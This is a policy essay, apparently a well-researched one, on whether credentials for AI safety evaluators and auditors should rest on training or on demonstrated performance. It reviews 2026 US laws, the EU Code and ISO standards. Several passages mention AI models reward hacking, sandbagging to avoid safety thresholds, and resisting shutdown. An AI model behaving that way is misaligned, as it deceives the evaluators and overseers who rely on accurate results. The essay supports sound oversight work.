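# Certifying AI safety evaluators and auditors: training and qualifications, or demonstrated performance?

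## What a credential for AI safety evaluators would certify

AI safety evaluators test AI models and systems for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. AI auditors check a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and report a conclusion. A credential for either job would be a formal statement by a third party that a person is fit to do it. Several US states passed laws in 2026 that provide for independent assessment of AI systems, but according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. People who want such a credential disagree about whether it should rest on a person's training, qualifications and experience, on how well the person does the work when checked, or on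 both.

### What evaluators and auditors do

An evaluator first has to choose what to test. The worry behind an evaluation is usually broad, for instance that a model could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, and the evaluator has to turn it into tasks that can be scored. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, distinguishes multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, which allow many correct responses and often need a written rubric for grading. The format matters because a model might answer every multiple-choice question about network security and still fail to break into a network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks for tests that measure what the evaluator says they measure and that resemble the conditions of real use. It also asks for confirmation that the system tested is the one the company deploys.

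The evaluator then has to draw out the model's full abilities, which specialists call elicitation. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, points out that a synonym or a changed spelling in the instructions can produce a notably different answer. An evaluator who tries only one wording may therefore report that a model cannot do something it can. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes elicitation as something to repeat and refine, and wants evaluators to monitor both the settings used to generate answers and the criteria used to score them, so that evaluations can be compared. Testing safeguards takes similar persistence, since a filter that stops a casual request may not stop a determined attacker.

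A test can run without an error message and still give the wrong score. The model may have seen the questions during training, found a way to collect points without doing the task (reward hacking), or deliberately underperformed to avoid triggering a safety threshold (sandbagging). As one precaution, Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive "canary" data in a test set, so that an evaluator can later find out whether a developer trained a model on it.

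Interpreting the results is a separate skill. If a model fails 40 hacking tasks out of 40, it may lack the ability, but the instructions may also have been poor, the test software may have broken, or the model may have been sandbagging. A competent evaluator can tell which of these explanations the data rule out. Kalkar and colleagues say that experienced evaluators should be able to show that they can design an evaluation, apply methods, interpret results, and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. The last is probably the hardest to do consistently, because clients are paying for an answer.

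The evaluator's last task is to write the report. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover what the evaluator did and did not examine, how much confidence the reader should have, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommended fixes. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and setting that the evaluator tested.

Auditors need many of the same skills as evaluators, but they start from a claim. A developer might state how much computing power it used to train a model, or that its safety team can delay a release. The auditor looks for evidence that the statement is true in company records, staff interviews and the model's behaviour, and compares the company's practices with the relevant standards. The auditor also has to decide how to interpret a refusal to provide access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a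 company withholds access without adequate justification.

Few people can do all of this. The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed named three areas of knowledge: technical, legal and policy, and risk management. They thought any one professional was unlikely to have depth in all three, and they preferred teams of specialists. A credential for an individual would therefore have to specify which part of the work it covers.

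### Why clients and the public cannot easily judge this work

An evaluator may find no danger because the model is safe or because the search was weak, and the report may read the same either way. The client often hired an outside evaluator because it lacked the expertise to do the evaluation. The public has even less to go on, since much of the evidence is confidential and the public sees at most a summary. An evaluator's mistakes may take years to surface, or may never surface if nobody exploits the fault the evaluator missed.

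Economists call this an information asymmetry, because the seller knows more about the quality of the service than the buyer does. Groves and colleagues find that companies have little evidence on which to judge providers of AI assurance, which includes both evaluation and auditing. Such an asymmetry usually leads to adverse selection. Careful providers charge more, and because buyers cannot see what the higher price pays for, careless providers undercut careful ones. Brundage and colleagues make this argument about AI developers, where less cautious companies can make similar safety claims at lower expense. It seems to apply to evaluators with little change.

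A credential is meant to solve this by having an expert examine the evaluator once, on behalf of everyone who will later rely on the work. It helps only if buyers can tell a demanding credential from an easy one. One interviewee in *Going pro?*, who had a stake in certification, conceded that some certifications "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that it is hard to know which is which. Groves and colleagues also say that a credential could backfire if experienced practitioners see no reason to get it, because it may then come to mark its holders as beginners.

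The public also needs evaluators to be impartial. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one, and even a skilled evaluator can be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues propose separate rules on funding and conflicts of interest to address this, and they warn against treating professional credentials as sufficient protection from bias.

### The kinds of credential, and who vouches for whom

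People use the vocabulary of credentials loosely, but four terms have fairly settled meanings:

- Certification is a credential that a body gives to a person who has met set criteria, usually for a limited time.
- Accreditation is recognition that an organisation is competent to certify, test or audit.
- A licence is legal permission, without which a person may not do the work at all.
- Registration is entry on an official list, such as the one California will require AI auditors to join by 2029. It may or may not involve a test of competence.

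Lawmakers have added a related category, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which a government designates as qualified to assess AI systems. The designation applies to the organisation and does not by itself certify anyone who works there.

A certificate of course completion and a certification show different things. Roosendaal's *What's the Difference Between a Certificate and a Certification?* explains that a certificate programme exists mainly to teach, and that its certificate shows that the participant met the course's learning goals. For a certification, an assessor compares a person with predetermined standards of knowledge, skill or competency, and the resulting credential is time-limited, according to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010). A certificate of attendance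 is weaker than either because it shows only that the person was there.

Readers cannot tell from the word "certified" what the assessor looked at. ISO/IEC 17024, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for bodies that certify people, defines qualification as demonstrated education, training or work experience, and competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results (ISO, 2026). The debate about AI evaluators is over nearly the same distinction. The standard allows an examination of competence to be written, oral, practical or observational, and leaves the choice to each certification scheme, so a multiple-choice paper and a week of supervised testing could both lead to certification under it.

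The privacy profession illustrates the whole chain. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) certifies privacy specialists in the United States through its CIPP/US credential. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in turn accredits IAPP, whose *ANAB Accreditation* lists four credentials that ANAB recognises under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024. ANAB belongs to an international arrangement through which accreditation bodies accept one another's decisions. According to Hulefeld's *ANSI's gold standard goes global*, the American body joined the arrangement for the certification of persons in October 2018. A single organisation, Global ACI, has managed it since January 2026 (ANAB, *Global Accreditation Cooperation*). At the top of the chain, the accreditation bodies inspect one another, which IAF (2026), one of Global ACI's two predecessors, calls peer evaluation.

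Only the certifier tests the specialist. The accreditor checks that the certifier works impartially and consistently, so every body in the chain can do its job properly even if the exam measures the wrong thing. IAPP's newer credential in AI governance is not among the four that ANAB recognises, although Kalkar and colleagues name it as a possible model for a "Certified Evaluation Professional".

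### The evidence a credential can rest on

Ruth Keller, an invented candidate, has a degree in physics, has completed a course in AI evaluation, and has worked for two years at a firm that tests AI models. These are training inputs, meaning things she has been through. A certifier could rely on them alone or also ask for several other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it would show about Keller | What it would leave open |
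|---|---|---|
| Degree | She learned physics, and some statistics and measurement with it | Whether this carries over to AI models |
| Completed course | She met the course's goals at the time | Whether she can manage without the course's guidance |
| Hours of experience | She spent two years around the work | What she did in those years, and how well |
| Knowledge exam | She can recall methods and reason about them | Whether she can carry them out |
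| Simulated task | She can do the work when she knows it is a test | Whether she does the same on an ordinary day |
| Reviewed real work | Her evaluations stood up to an expert's inspection | Anything she did or missed that the files do not record |
| Later outcomes | Whether the models she passed went on to cause harm | How much of that was her doing |

Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, set out a pyramid for assessing clinicians with four levels: knows, knows how, shows how, does. For an AI safety evaluator, the lowest level would be knowing what sandbagging is. The second would be describing on paper a way to detect it, the third detecting it in an exercise, and the highest detecting it at work, with a deadline and no examiner present. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller held that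 no single method could capture the complexity of medical practice. He also held that each level needs its own methods.

Degrees and years of experience fall outside the pyramid because they describe a person's history and involve no test by the certifier. A degree involves exams, but a certifier who accepts one is relying on the university's assessment. A knowledge exam falls between training inputs and demonstrated performance. It tests the candidate, but only on the two lower levels, and Keller could pass it without ever having run an evaluation.

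Demonstrated performance begins at "shows how". One form is the proficiency test, a task whose right answer the organiser already knows. Another is the auditing game, in which the organisers deliberately give a model a hidden flaw and ask auditors to find it. To test "does", an assessor has to look at real work, or slip a proficiency test into it without the practitioner's knowledge (a blind proficiency test). Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, draws the same boundary for doctors: simulations belong to the lower levels, and observation counts as work-based only if it is routine or covert. He also called it a "sensible but still unproved" belief that assessments of actual practice reflect routine performance much better than tests do.

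Later outcomes look like the best evidence but are hard to use. Norcini says both things about patients' outcomes and gives four reasons for the difficulty: results come from teams rather than individual doctors, patients with the same condition differ in how ill they are, doctors see different mixes of conditions, and a fair estimate needs a large number of cases. All four problems look worse in AI evaluation. Keller might contribute to a dozen evaluations a year, each of a different model and each with colleagues, and if a developer repairs the faults she finds, the outcome that would have proved her right never occurs. Counting cases avoids most of these difficulties, and Norcini cites a large body of research that associates higher volume with better care, but a count doesn't show that anyone did the work properly.

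### Two errors and four positions

A credential can mistakenly certify incompetent evaluators or exclude competent ones. In the first case, clients and the public rely on evaluations that miss dangers, and rely on them more heavily because the evaluators are certified. The second error is less visible but harmful in a field where, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Excluding capable people from other backgrounds would leave the scrutiny of AI to a small group.

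Raising or lowering the bar mostly trades one error for the other. Groves and colleagues observe that simple, broad requirements let more people in but reveal less about competence, while requiring real-world experience limits participation. If the rule were five years of experience, Keller would fail however good she is, and if it were the course alone, she would pass along with everyone else who completed it. To reduce both errors, a certifier needs a better measure, one that is reliable (the same person would get the same result again) and valid (the result supports the conclusion that the person can do the job).

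Four positions on what to measure follow from this:

- A credential should rest on training and qualifications, because a certifier can verify degrees, courses and supervised experience for every candidate, and good preparation makes good work more likely.
- A credential should rest on demonstrated performance, because the surest evidence that someone can evaluate an AI system is that they have done it well under examination or in work that others reviewed.
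- A credential should require both, because a test samples only part of the job and a training record cannot show how well anyone does it.
- Oversight bodies should check finished audits and the firms that produce them instead of certifying individuals, because teams do the work and the public relies on the result.

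## What current laws and AI credentials require

The AI audit laws and bills of 2026 mostly regulate organisations. They require an auditing organisation to list its qualifications or to employ people with enough expertise, and they usually let a government agency decide how much is enough. California's two statutes and the main federal bill do not require individuals to pass a test. Several issuers sell credentials to individuals, and most of these involve an exam, but the exam nearly always tests knowledge.

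### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a register that AI auditors must join, and SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their sponsors spoke mainly about independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework."

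From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Registration will work like a licence, but without the test of competence that people tend to associate with one. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), Keller, the invented candidate, could register as a sole auditor by filling in a form with her business details, the state laws under which she audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations she holds, and a description of her services in up to 500 words. An auditor with no certifications could also register, because the law only requires auditors to list the ones they have.

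The most informative item on the form is probably the standard operating procedure. Keller would have to name the standards she applies and describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of her methods. An expert could learn a lot from that, but Keller may redact trade secrets, and the law does not require the state to judge whether her methods are any good.

AB 1405 does require a registered auditor to ensure that the people assigned to an audit "collectively possess" the knowledge, skills and abilities to perform it, including any specialised expertise the subject needs. This fits the preference for teams that Groves and colleagues reported. But the auditing firm decides whether its own team is good enough, and the state gets involved only afterwards. Members of the public can report misconduct, the Government Operations Agency may investigate, and a violation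 is grounds for removal from the register once the auditor has had a chance to correct or contest it. Complaints may be a poor way to find incompetent auditors, since clients and the public cannot easily tell a weak audit from a strong one.

The agency could make the rule stricter without new legislation, because AB 1405 requires auditors to comply with any additional professional standards the agency adopts, including standards on competence. The agency might use this power to require an exam or a practical test, though the law doesn't oblige it to.

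The law treats licensed public accountants and accounting firms as meeting its standards on independence and team competence if they follow their profession's own rules, which include professional competence and due care. The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, then investigates complaints about them. An accountant's licence shows training in accounting and auditing, but not whether the holder can tell a safe AI model from one that is sandbagging. The professional rules should stop accountants from taking on work beyond their ability, but accountants are again the first to judge whether they can do the work.

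AB 1405 also has a narrower scope than its title suggests. It defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who tests a model's hacking ability for a developer, for reasons unrelated to legal compliance, seems to fall outside this definition, so the register will cover AI auditors better than AI safety evaluators.

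Every registered auditor must display a registration number on advertisements for covered audits. The state must also publish a notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement. A client who sees only the advertisement could easily mistake the number for a mark of quality.

### What an IVO will have to show

SB 813 comes closer to requiring proof of ability. The enacted text, as given by CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated "as having demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. An applicant must submit the qualifications that demonstrate its competence, the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check the application.

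The statute allows expertise to be "demonstrated" through either credentials or performance. An applicant might submit its staff's CVs, in which case the designation would rest on their training, or the agency might give applicants a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the organisation can assess risks with respect to a system "in operation", whether it engages personnel with "sufficient technical expertise", and whether it manages conflicts of interest and stays independent. The law doesn't define "sufficient", but the reference to systems in operation would give the agency some support if it wanted a practical trial.

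The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its criteria with established audit standards. This alignment may lead the agency to rely on qualifications and experience, as older professions do, simply because those standards already exist. It would have fewer existing models for testing performance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to remains notoriously difficult. To test evaluators, the agency would therefore first need test cases on which experts agree.

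As written, the rules make designation easier to lose than registration. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending designation, and these must take account of false statements in an application or audit report, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that gives reasonable grounds to doubt the organisation's competence. A designated IVO must also report annually on its standards and methods.

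No developer has to hire an IVO. Hiring one gives a developer some help in court, because SB 813 makes an audit performed to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. An earlier version of the bill created a rebuttable presumption that a developer had exercised reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. Under that presumption, a weak test for designating organisations would have protected developers who had not exercised reasonable care. The enacted wording reduces the harm from designating the wrong organisation.

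### The deadlines and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. Published accounts conflict on when the register will open. Mondaq's legal summary (2026) gives May 1, 2027 in its description of AB 1405 but December 1, 2027 in its list of deadlines. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives December 1 for the register and May 1 for the IVO application requirements and criteria. December is very likely right for the register, and the May date in the legal summary looks like the IVO deadline, given by mistake. The ban on unregistered auditing still starts in 2029.

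So the agency has until May 1, 2027 to say what "sufficient technical expertise" means. SB 813 had given it until January 1, 2028.

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws by November 16, 2026. The agency published them that day in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, and Newsom presented them two days later, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the recommendations as outside experts, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

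The report recommends that California license IVOs and make independent testing mandatory for large frontier developers, which build the most advanced models. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that failed to maintain enough independence or technical expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Licensed organisations would turn state standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations are not binding, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

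If they do, competence will matter more, because the work would be much harder than checking paperwork. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the September order had already raised the possibility of IVOs working inside the laboratories and verifying that an emergency shutdown works. An organisation could be good at comparing a company's practices with its published safety framework but not know how to test a shutdown mechanism against a model that resists it. A single licence covering all of this work would therefore be weak evidence that its holder can do any particular part.

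### Other states and Congress

Illinois goes further than California by requiring developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, under SB 315. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law's rules on auditors' access and on retaining and publishing results, but mentions no credential for auditors. Connecticut has chosen a pilot. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verification organizations and recommend a law, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

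The most detailed proposal is the federal FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It sets different requirements for two kinds of auditor, depending on the size of the developer.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", which includes "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety. Such experience is rather indirect evidence of competence. An accounting firm could satisfy that part by having hired AI specialists in the past, and the bill does not specify how to establish whether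 those specialists were good.

Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the official the bill calls the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would cover the organisation's benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and the technical qualifications of its assessors, including subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

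Up to this point the licence depends on documents, but two later provisions would check how well the organisation does the work. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which comes close to an expert review of real work. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

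The second provision ties the licence to later outcomes, which raises the difficulties that Norcini described for doctors. Catastrophes are rare, so the Under Secretary would often have to judge from other evidence whether protection had been adequate. The bill defines adequacy as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, and experts might disagree about whether a given model meets that definition. Still, the provision gives an IVO a strong reason to write down every weakness it finds. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing the licence would have to provide much of the deterrence that the threat of being sued provides in other professions.

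The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that, according to Trahan's office, it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that by November Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws.

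### The White House accord, the EU and the UK

Companies will need auditors before any of these licensing systems exist. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after that deadline. With no accepted credential to ask for, the companies will presumably choose auditors based on reputation and past work.

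The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about evaluators' qualifications. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. For evaluation teams, the Code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or comparable research experience, several years of relevant work, or having designed an evaluation method that has passed peer review or is widely used. Most of these reflect training and experience. The last is closer to demonstrated performance because other experts have examined the person's work, though designing a good method and applying one carefully are different skills.

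The Code also lets a company go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searched early and could not find one. The company must then take the added uncertainty into account. This keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a model, but it also means that a strict reading of "adequately qualified" could lead to fewer outside evaluations.

In September 2025, the UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. It proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, to prepare for possible certification or registration of professionals later. This order makes sense because a certifier has to know which skills the job requires before it can decide how to check them. Of the four plans in Washington, Sacramento, Brussels and London, this one deals most directly with credentials for individuals, but it is also the furthest from having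 legal force.

### The credentials on offer

Individuals can already buy a range of AI credentials, including some for auditors. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), and the training company BABL AI certifies auditors of AI and algorithms. PECB and Certiprof, two certification companies, certify Lead Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Among the broader credentials, IAPP's AI Governance Professional (AIGP) covers law and governance, the engineering association IEEE offers CertifAIEd on AI ethics, and the Cloud Security Alliance offers Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE). OffSec, which trains security testers, offers OSAI, a credential in attacking AI systems.

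The table gives their terms as of 2025 or early 2026. Issuers often revise these terms. A question mark means the point needs checking with the issuer.

| Credential | Course | Experience | Knowledge exam | Practical task | Review of real work | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA AAIA | Optional | An existing audit credential, such as ISACA's CISA or an accountant's licence | 90 multiple-choice questions | None | None | Yearly continuing education |
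| IAPP AIGP | Optional | None | 100 multiple-choice questions | None | None | Every two years |
| PECB Lead Auditor | Five days, including the exam | Five years' work, two of them in AI, and 300 hours of auditing | Yes | None | None | Every three years |
| Certiprof Lead Auditor | ? | ? | 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes | None in the advertised exam | ? | ? |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Yes | One year of using AI at work | Yes | ? | ? | Every three years |
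| TAISE | Yes | None | Yes | None | None | ? |
| BABL AI auditor | A series of online courses | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| OffSec OSAI | Yes | ? | None | Yes, a hands-on exam | None | ? |

The columns for practical tasks and for review of real work are mostly empty. OSAI is the clear exception on practical tasks, because candidates must attack AI systems to pass. Its exam covers the part of an evaluator's job that involves testing safeguards, but it is a weaker test of whether a candidate would recognise that a failed attack doesn't prove the safeguards work. No issuer in the table is known to read a candidate's real audits before awarding the credential.

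Most of these credentials test no higher than "knows" or "knows how" on Miller's pyramid. Even a good multiple-choice question about a suspicious result gives the candidate a list of explanations to choose from. In real work, the evaluator has to notice that something is wrong and then come up with the possible explanations.

ISACA's experience rule resembles California's treatment of accountants. AAIA candidates must already hold an audit credential, so ISACA tests only their knowledge of AI and relies on an earlier certifier for evidence that they can audit. This saves effort if auditing skill carries over to AI. The rule also excludes Keller, who has tested AI models for two years but holds no audit credential, while admitting an experienced IT auditor who has never tested one.

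### Two Lead Auditors

The two ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor credentials are both for people who audit management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for AI. A Lead Auditor would check, for instance, that a developer assesses risks before a release and keeps records of the assessments. The job does not include running the model to see whether a risk assessment was correct.

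PECB awards several grades on the basis of one exam, and separates the candidates who pass only by their experience. Those with no experience become Provisional Auditors. The Auditor grade requires two years of work and 200 hours of auditing, and Lead Auditor requires five years and 300 hours. If Keller took the course and answered every exam question correctly, her two years at the testing firm would still be too few for Lead Auditor, and if she has never audited a management system, she has none of the hours. A candidate who barely passed but had the required years and hours would become a Lead Auditor.

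Three hundred hours is useful experience. It is about seven and a half weeks of full-time work, long enough to interview staff, go through records and deal with a client who disputes a finding. But a count of hours doesn't measure how many faults the auditor missed.

Certiprof advertises an exam of 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes, or 90 seconds per question. That might be enough to check whether someone knows the clauses of the standard and the usual stages of an audit. It cannot show whether they can lead an audit team, and it leaves little time for a case with conflicting evidence. It is therefore important to check what Certiprof requires besides the exam. If it also requires documented auditing experience, its credential is similar in kind to PECB's, but if it requires only the exam, someone could hold the title of Lead Auditor without ever having taken part in an audit.

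A client is unlikely to see this difference. On California's register, both credentials would appear in the same self-reported list of "relevant certifications or accreditations." AB 1405 does not require the state to explain how auditors earn either one.

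## The case for certifying training and qualifications

On this view, a certifier should judge candidates by what they have studied and where they have worked, and rely little on a final test. The fullest argument for it in AI concerns the engineers who build AI systems. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an article for the legal website Lawfare, proposed requiring these engineers to have a degree from an accredited university and a licence, which they would lose if they broke the profession's codes. Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* that people have debated professionalising software engineers for decades.

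Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, develops the proposal at length. According to her, most professions began with university courses that gradually converged on a shared curriculum. Professional associations grew out of those courses, and compulsory licences came last. She would let a licensing board decide whether testing models counts as AI engineering, so the licence might not cover AI safety evaluators. She also wants engineers to demonstrate competence before admission, but training comes first in her scheme, and most of her reasons for it apply to evaluators too.

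### What a course can cover and a test cannot

Serious faults in AI models are probably rare compared with the number of evaluations. If a certifier gives Keller a week of test cases, only a few can contain such a fault, so a good result is weak evidence of how she would handle the many kinds of fault the test left out. A course lasts months, and its teachers can deliberately include rare cases. Medical students likewise learn to recognise diseases they may never see in practice.

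Filling a test with rare faults would lead candidates to expect one in every case, which is unlike ordinary work, and the test would still cover only a few. The weakness of the argument for training is that Keller could meet the rare cases on a course and still not recognise one later. The argument depends on training carrying over into work, which is an empirical question.

Many serious mistakes are simple ones. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built during the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the virus. One review Sharma cites examined 62 diagnostic models and found none fit for clinical use, and reviewers blamed basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested them. A good course in statistics and experimental design should prevent such errors. The example doesn't entirely favour degrees, though, because many of those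 researchers presumably had them. Training also helps only the engineers who don't know how to build better systems, and Sharma says others are told not to build them.

A curriculum can also include subjects that are hard to test through a task. An exam cannot show whether evaluators would leak a client's secrets, but a course can teach them what they must keep confidential, when to report a danger and when to withdraw. Kalkar and colleagues want training to develop such norms, and they endorse a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold shares in it. Training does not guarantee that evaluators will follow this rule, but those who have never heard of it may break it unknowingly, and a practical test on a model with a hidden flaw would not show whether they know it.

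AI degrees already have many courses in common, according to Sharma, but very few make safety, security or ethics compulsory. A certifier would therefore have to specify which courses count, because accepting any AI degree would lose much of the benefit of certifying training.

### What a certifier can check now

According to Kalkar and colleagues, no proficiency tests for AI evaluators exist yet. They advise whoever designates IVOs to assess "what can be verified now", meaning technical expertise, domain expertise and documented quality management, and to expand the requirements as methods mature. The same reasoning applies to individuals. Keller's university can confirm her degree this week, and her employer can confirm her two years of work.

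This supports certifying training and qualifications only as an interim step, since the same paper recommends proficiency tests for evaluators in the longer run. It also lists evaluation curricula among the things that do not exist. The argument is therefore stronger for relying on general degrees and work records than on specialised courses, which, like the tests, would have to be created first.

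Unlike tests, which only assess the people who take them, courses produce more evaluators. A course could train a hospital statistician or a network engineer to evaluate AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues think the field needs this investment in training to grow, and they worry that today's evaluators share social circles and views about AI risk with the developers' staff. Courses at ordinary universities might bring in people from outside those circles.

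Unlike optional courses, compulsory ones may shrink the pool of evaluators by excluding people who cannot spare the time or money. Sharma concedes that licensing can lead to absurd requirements. Cosmetologists in the United States, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that critics have not shown licensing to be harmful in general, and that even they accept it where consumers cannot judge quality for themselves. AI evaluation is such a case, but this argument only supports having some barrier to entry, which could as easily be a demanding test as a long course.

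Documented criteria are also cheap to apply and easy to defend on appeal. If a certifier requires ten days of auditing and Keller has done seven, a clerk can confirm this from her records, and she can dispute little except the records. But if an examiner fails her because her report missed a subtle fault, she could argue that her interpretation was reasonable, and another expert might agree. Documented criteria are therefore attractive to a certifier with a small budget and some applicants who may sue.

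Certifiers seem to miss fixed experience requirements when a standard drops them. European Accreditation (2025), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, published a question about the standard for bodies that audit information security. An earlier version had required four years of experience in information technology, and the questioner asked whether six months or a year would now be enough. The question is reasonable, but it suggests that the four years was largely a convention, since the old figure did not help anyone work out how much less would be enough.

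### What ISO/IEC 42006 accepts as evidence

The most detailed existing rules on who may audit AI management systems are in ISO/IEC 42006, a standard that ISO/IEC (2025) published in July 2025. It applies to the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard behind the two Lead Auditor credentials. It doesn't give individuals a credential of their own, but it tells those bodies which people they may select as auditors. Each auditor must have:

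- education or professional training at a level equivalent to university;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covered audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the last five years;
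- up-to-date knowledge of AI and auditing, maintained through professional development and further audits.

The certification body must also be able to show that each auditor holds recognised qualifications specific to AI management systems and, where applicable, is registered as an auditor and has completed training courses. The five criteria also apply to the staff who review audit reports and handle appeals.

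Keller would meet the first criterion with her physics degree, and her two years of testing models should cover the required year of AI-related experience. She would fail the second because she has too few years of experience overall, and probably the fourth because she has done too few audits. The thresholds are not especially high. Ten audit days come to about 80 hours, compared with the 300 hours that PECB requires of its Lead Auditors.

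The standard requires supervised practice as well as documents. Auditing experience counts only if a more experienced auditor supervised and evaluated the candidate. It must include at least one audit for a first or renewed certificate and one of the surveillance audits in between, and the candidate must have helped review documents, assess how the company put its policies into practice, and write the report. Where applicable, another authorised auditor must have witnessed the candidate's audits of AI management systems.

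ISO/IEC 42006 builds on a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires a competent evaluator to watch each new auditor conduct an audit. A certification body asked whether it could skip this if a previous employer had already observed the auditor. European Accreditation's *Question 48.1 Monitoring for initial competence evaluation* (2024) says it can't, because the new employer is responsible for the auditor's competence. Accreditors therefore don't treat even a good record as sufficient.

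The standard is thus only a partial precedent for relying on training inputs. Its thresholds all concern education and time, but someone must also observe auditors at work before they are fully authorised. The observer can notice if a candidate forgets to ask for the risk assessment or accepts a vague answer. However, neither the observer nor the candidate knows in advance what is wrong with the company, so a fault that both miss will not count against the candidate.

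ISO/IEC acknowledges that one person may not have every competence the job needs, and it lets audit teams divide some of the knowledge between them. Every auditor must understand the basic concepts of AI and the client's line of business, for example, but only some members of the team need to know about machine learning methods and software development. This makes the breadth argument more workable, because no single curriculum has to cover everything.

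A new field also starts with few people qualified to supervise others. Team leaders need experience of all stages of at least three management system audits, supervised by an auditor who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few auditors can have done three AI audits when the standard came out, so it accepts three information security audits instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. A credential for AI safety evaluators would need a similar concession, and during that period some people would be certified based on experience in a neighbouring field.

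### Admission to the bar by degree

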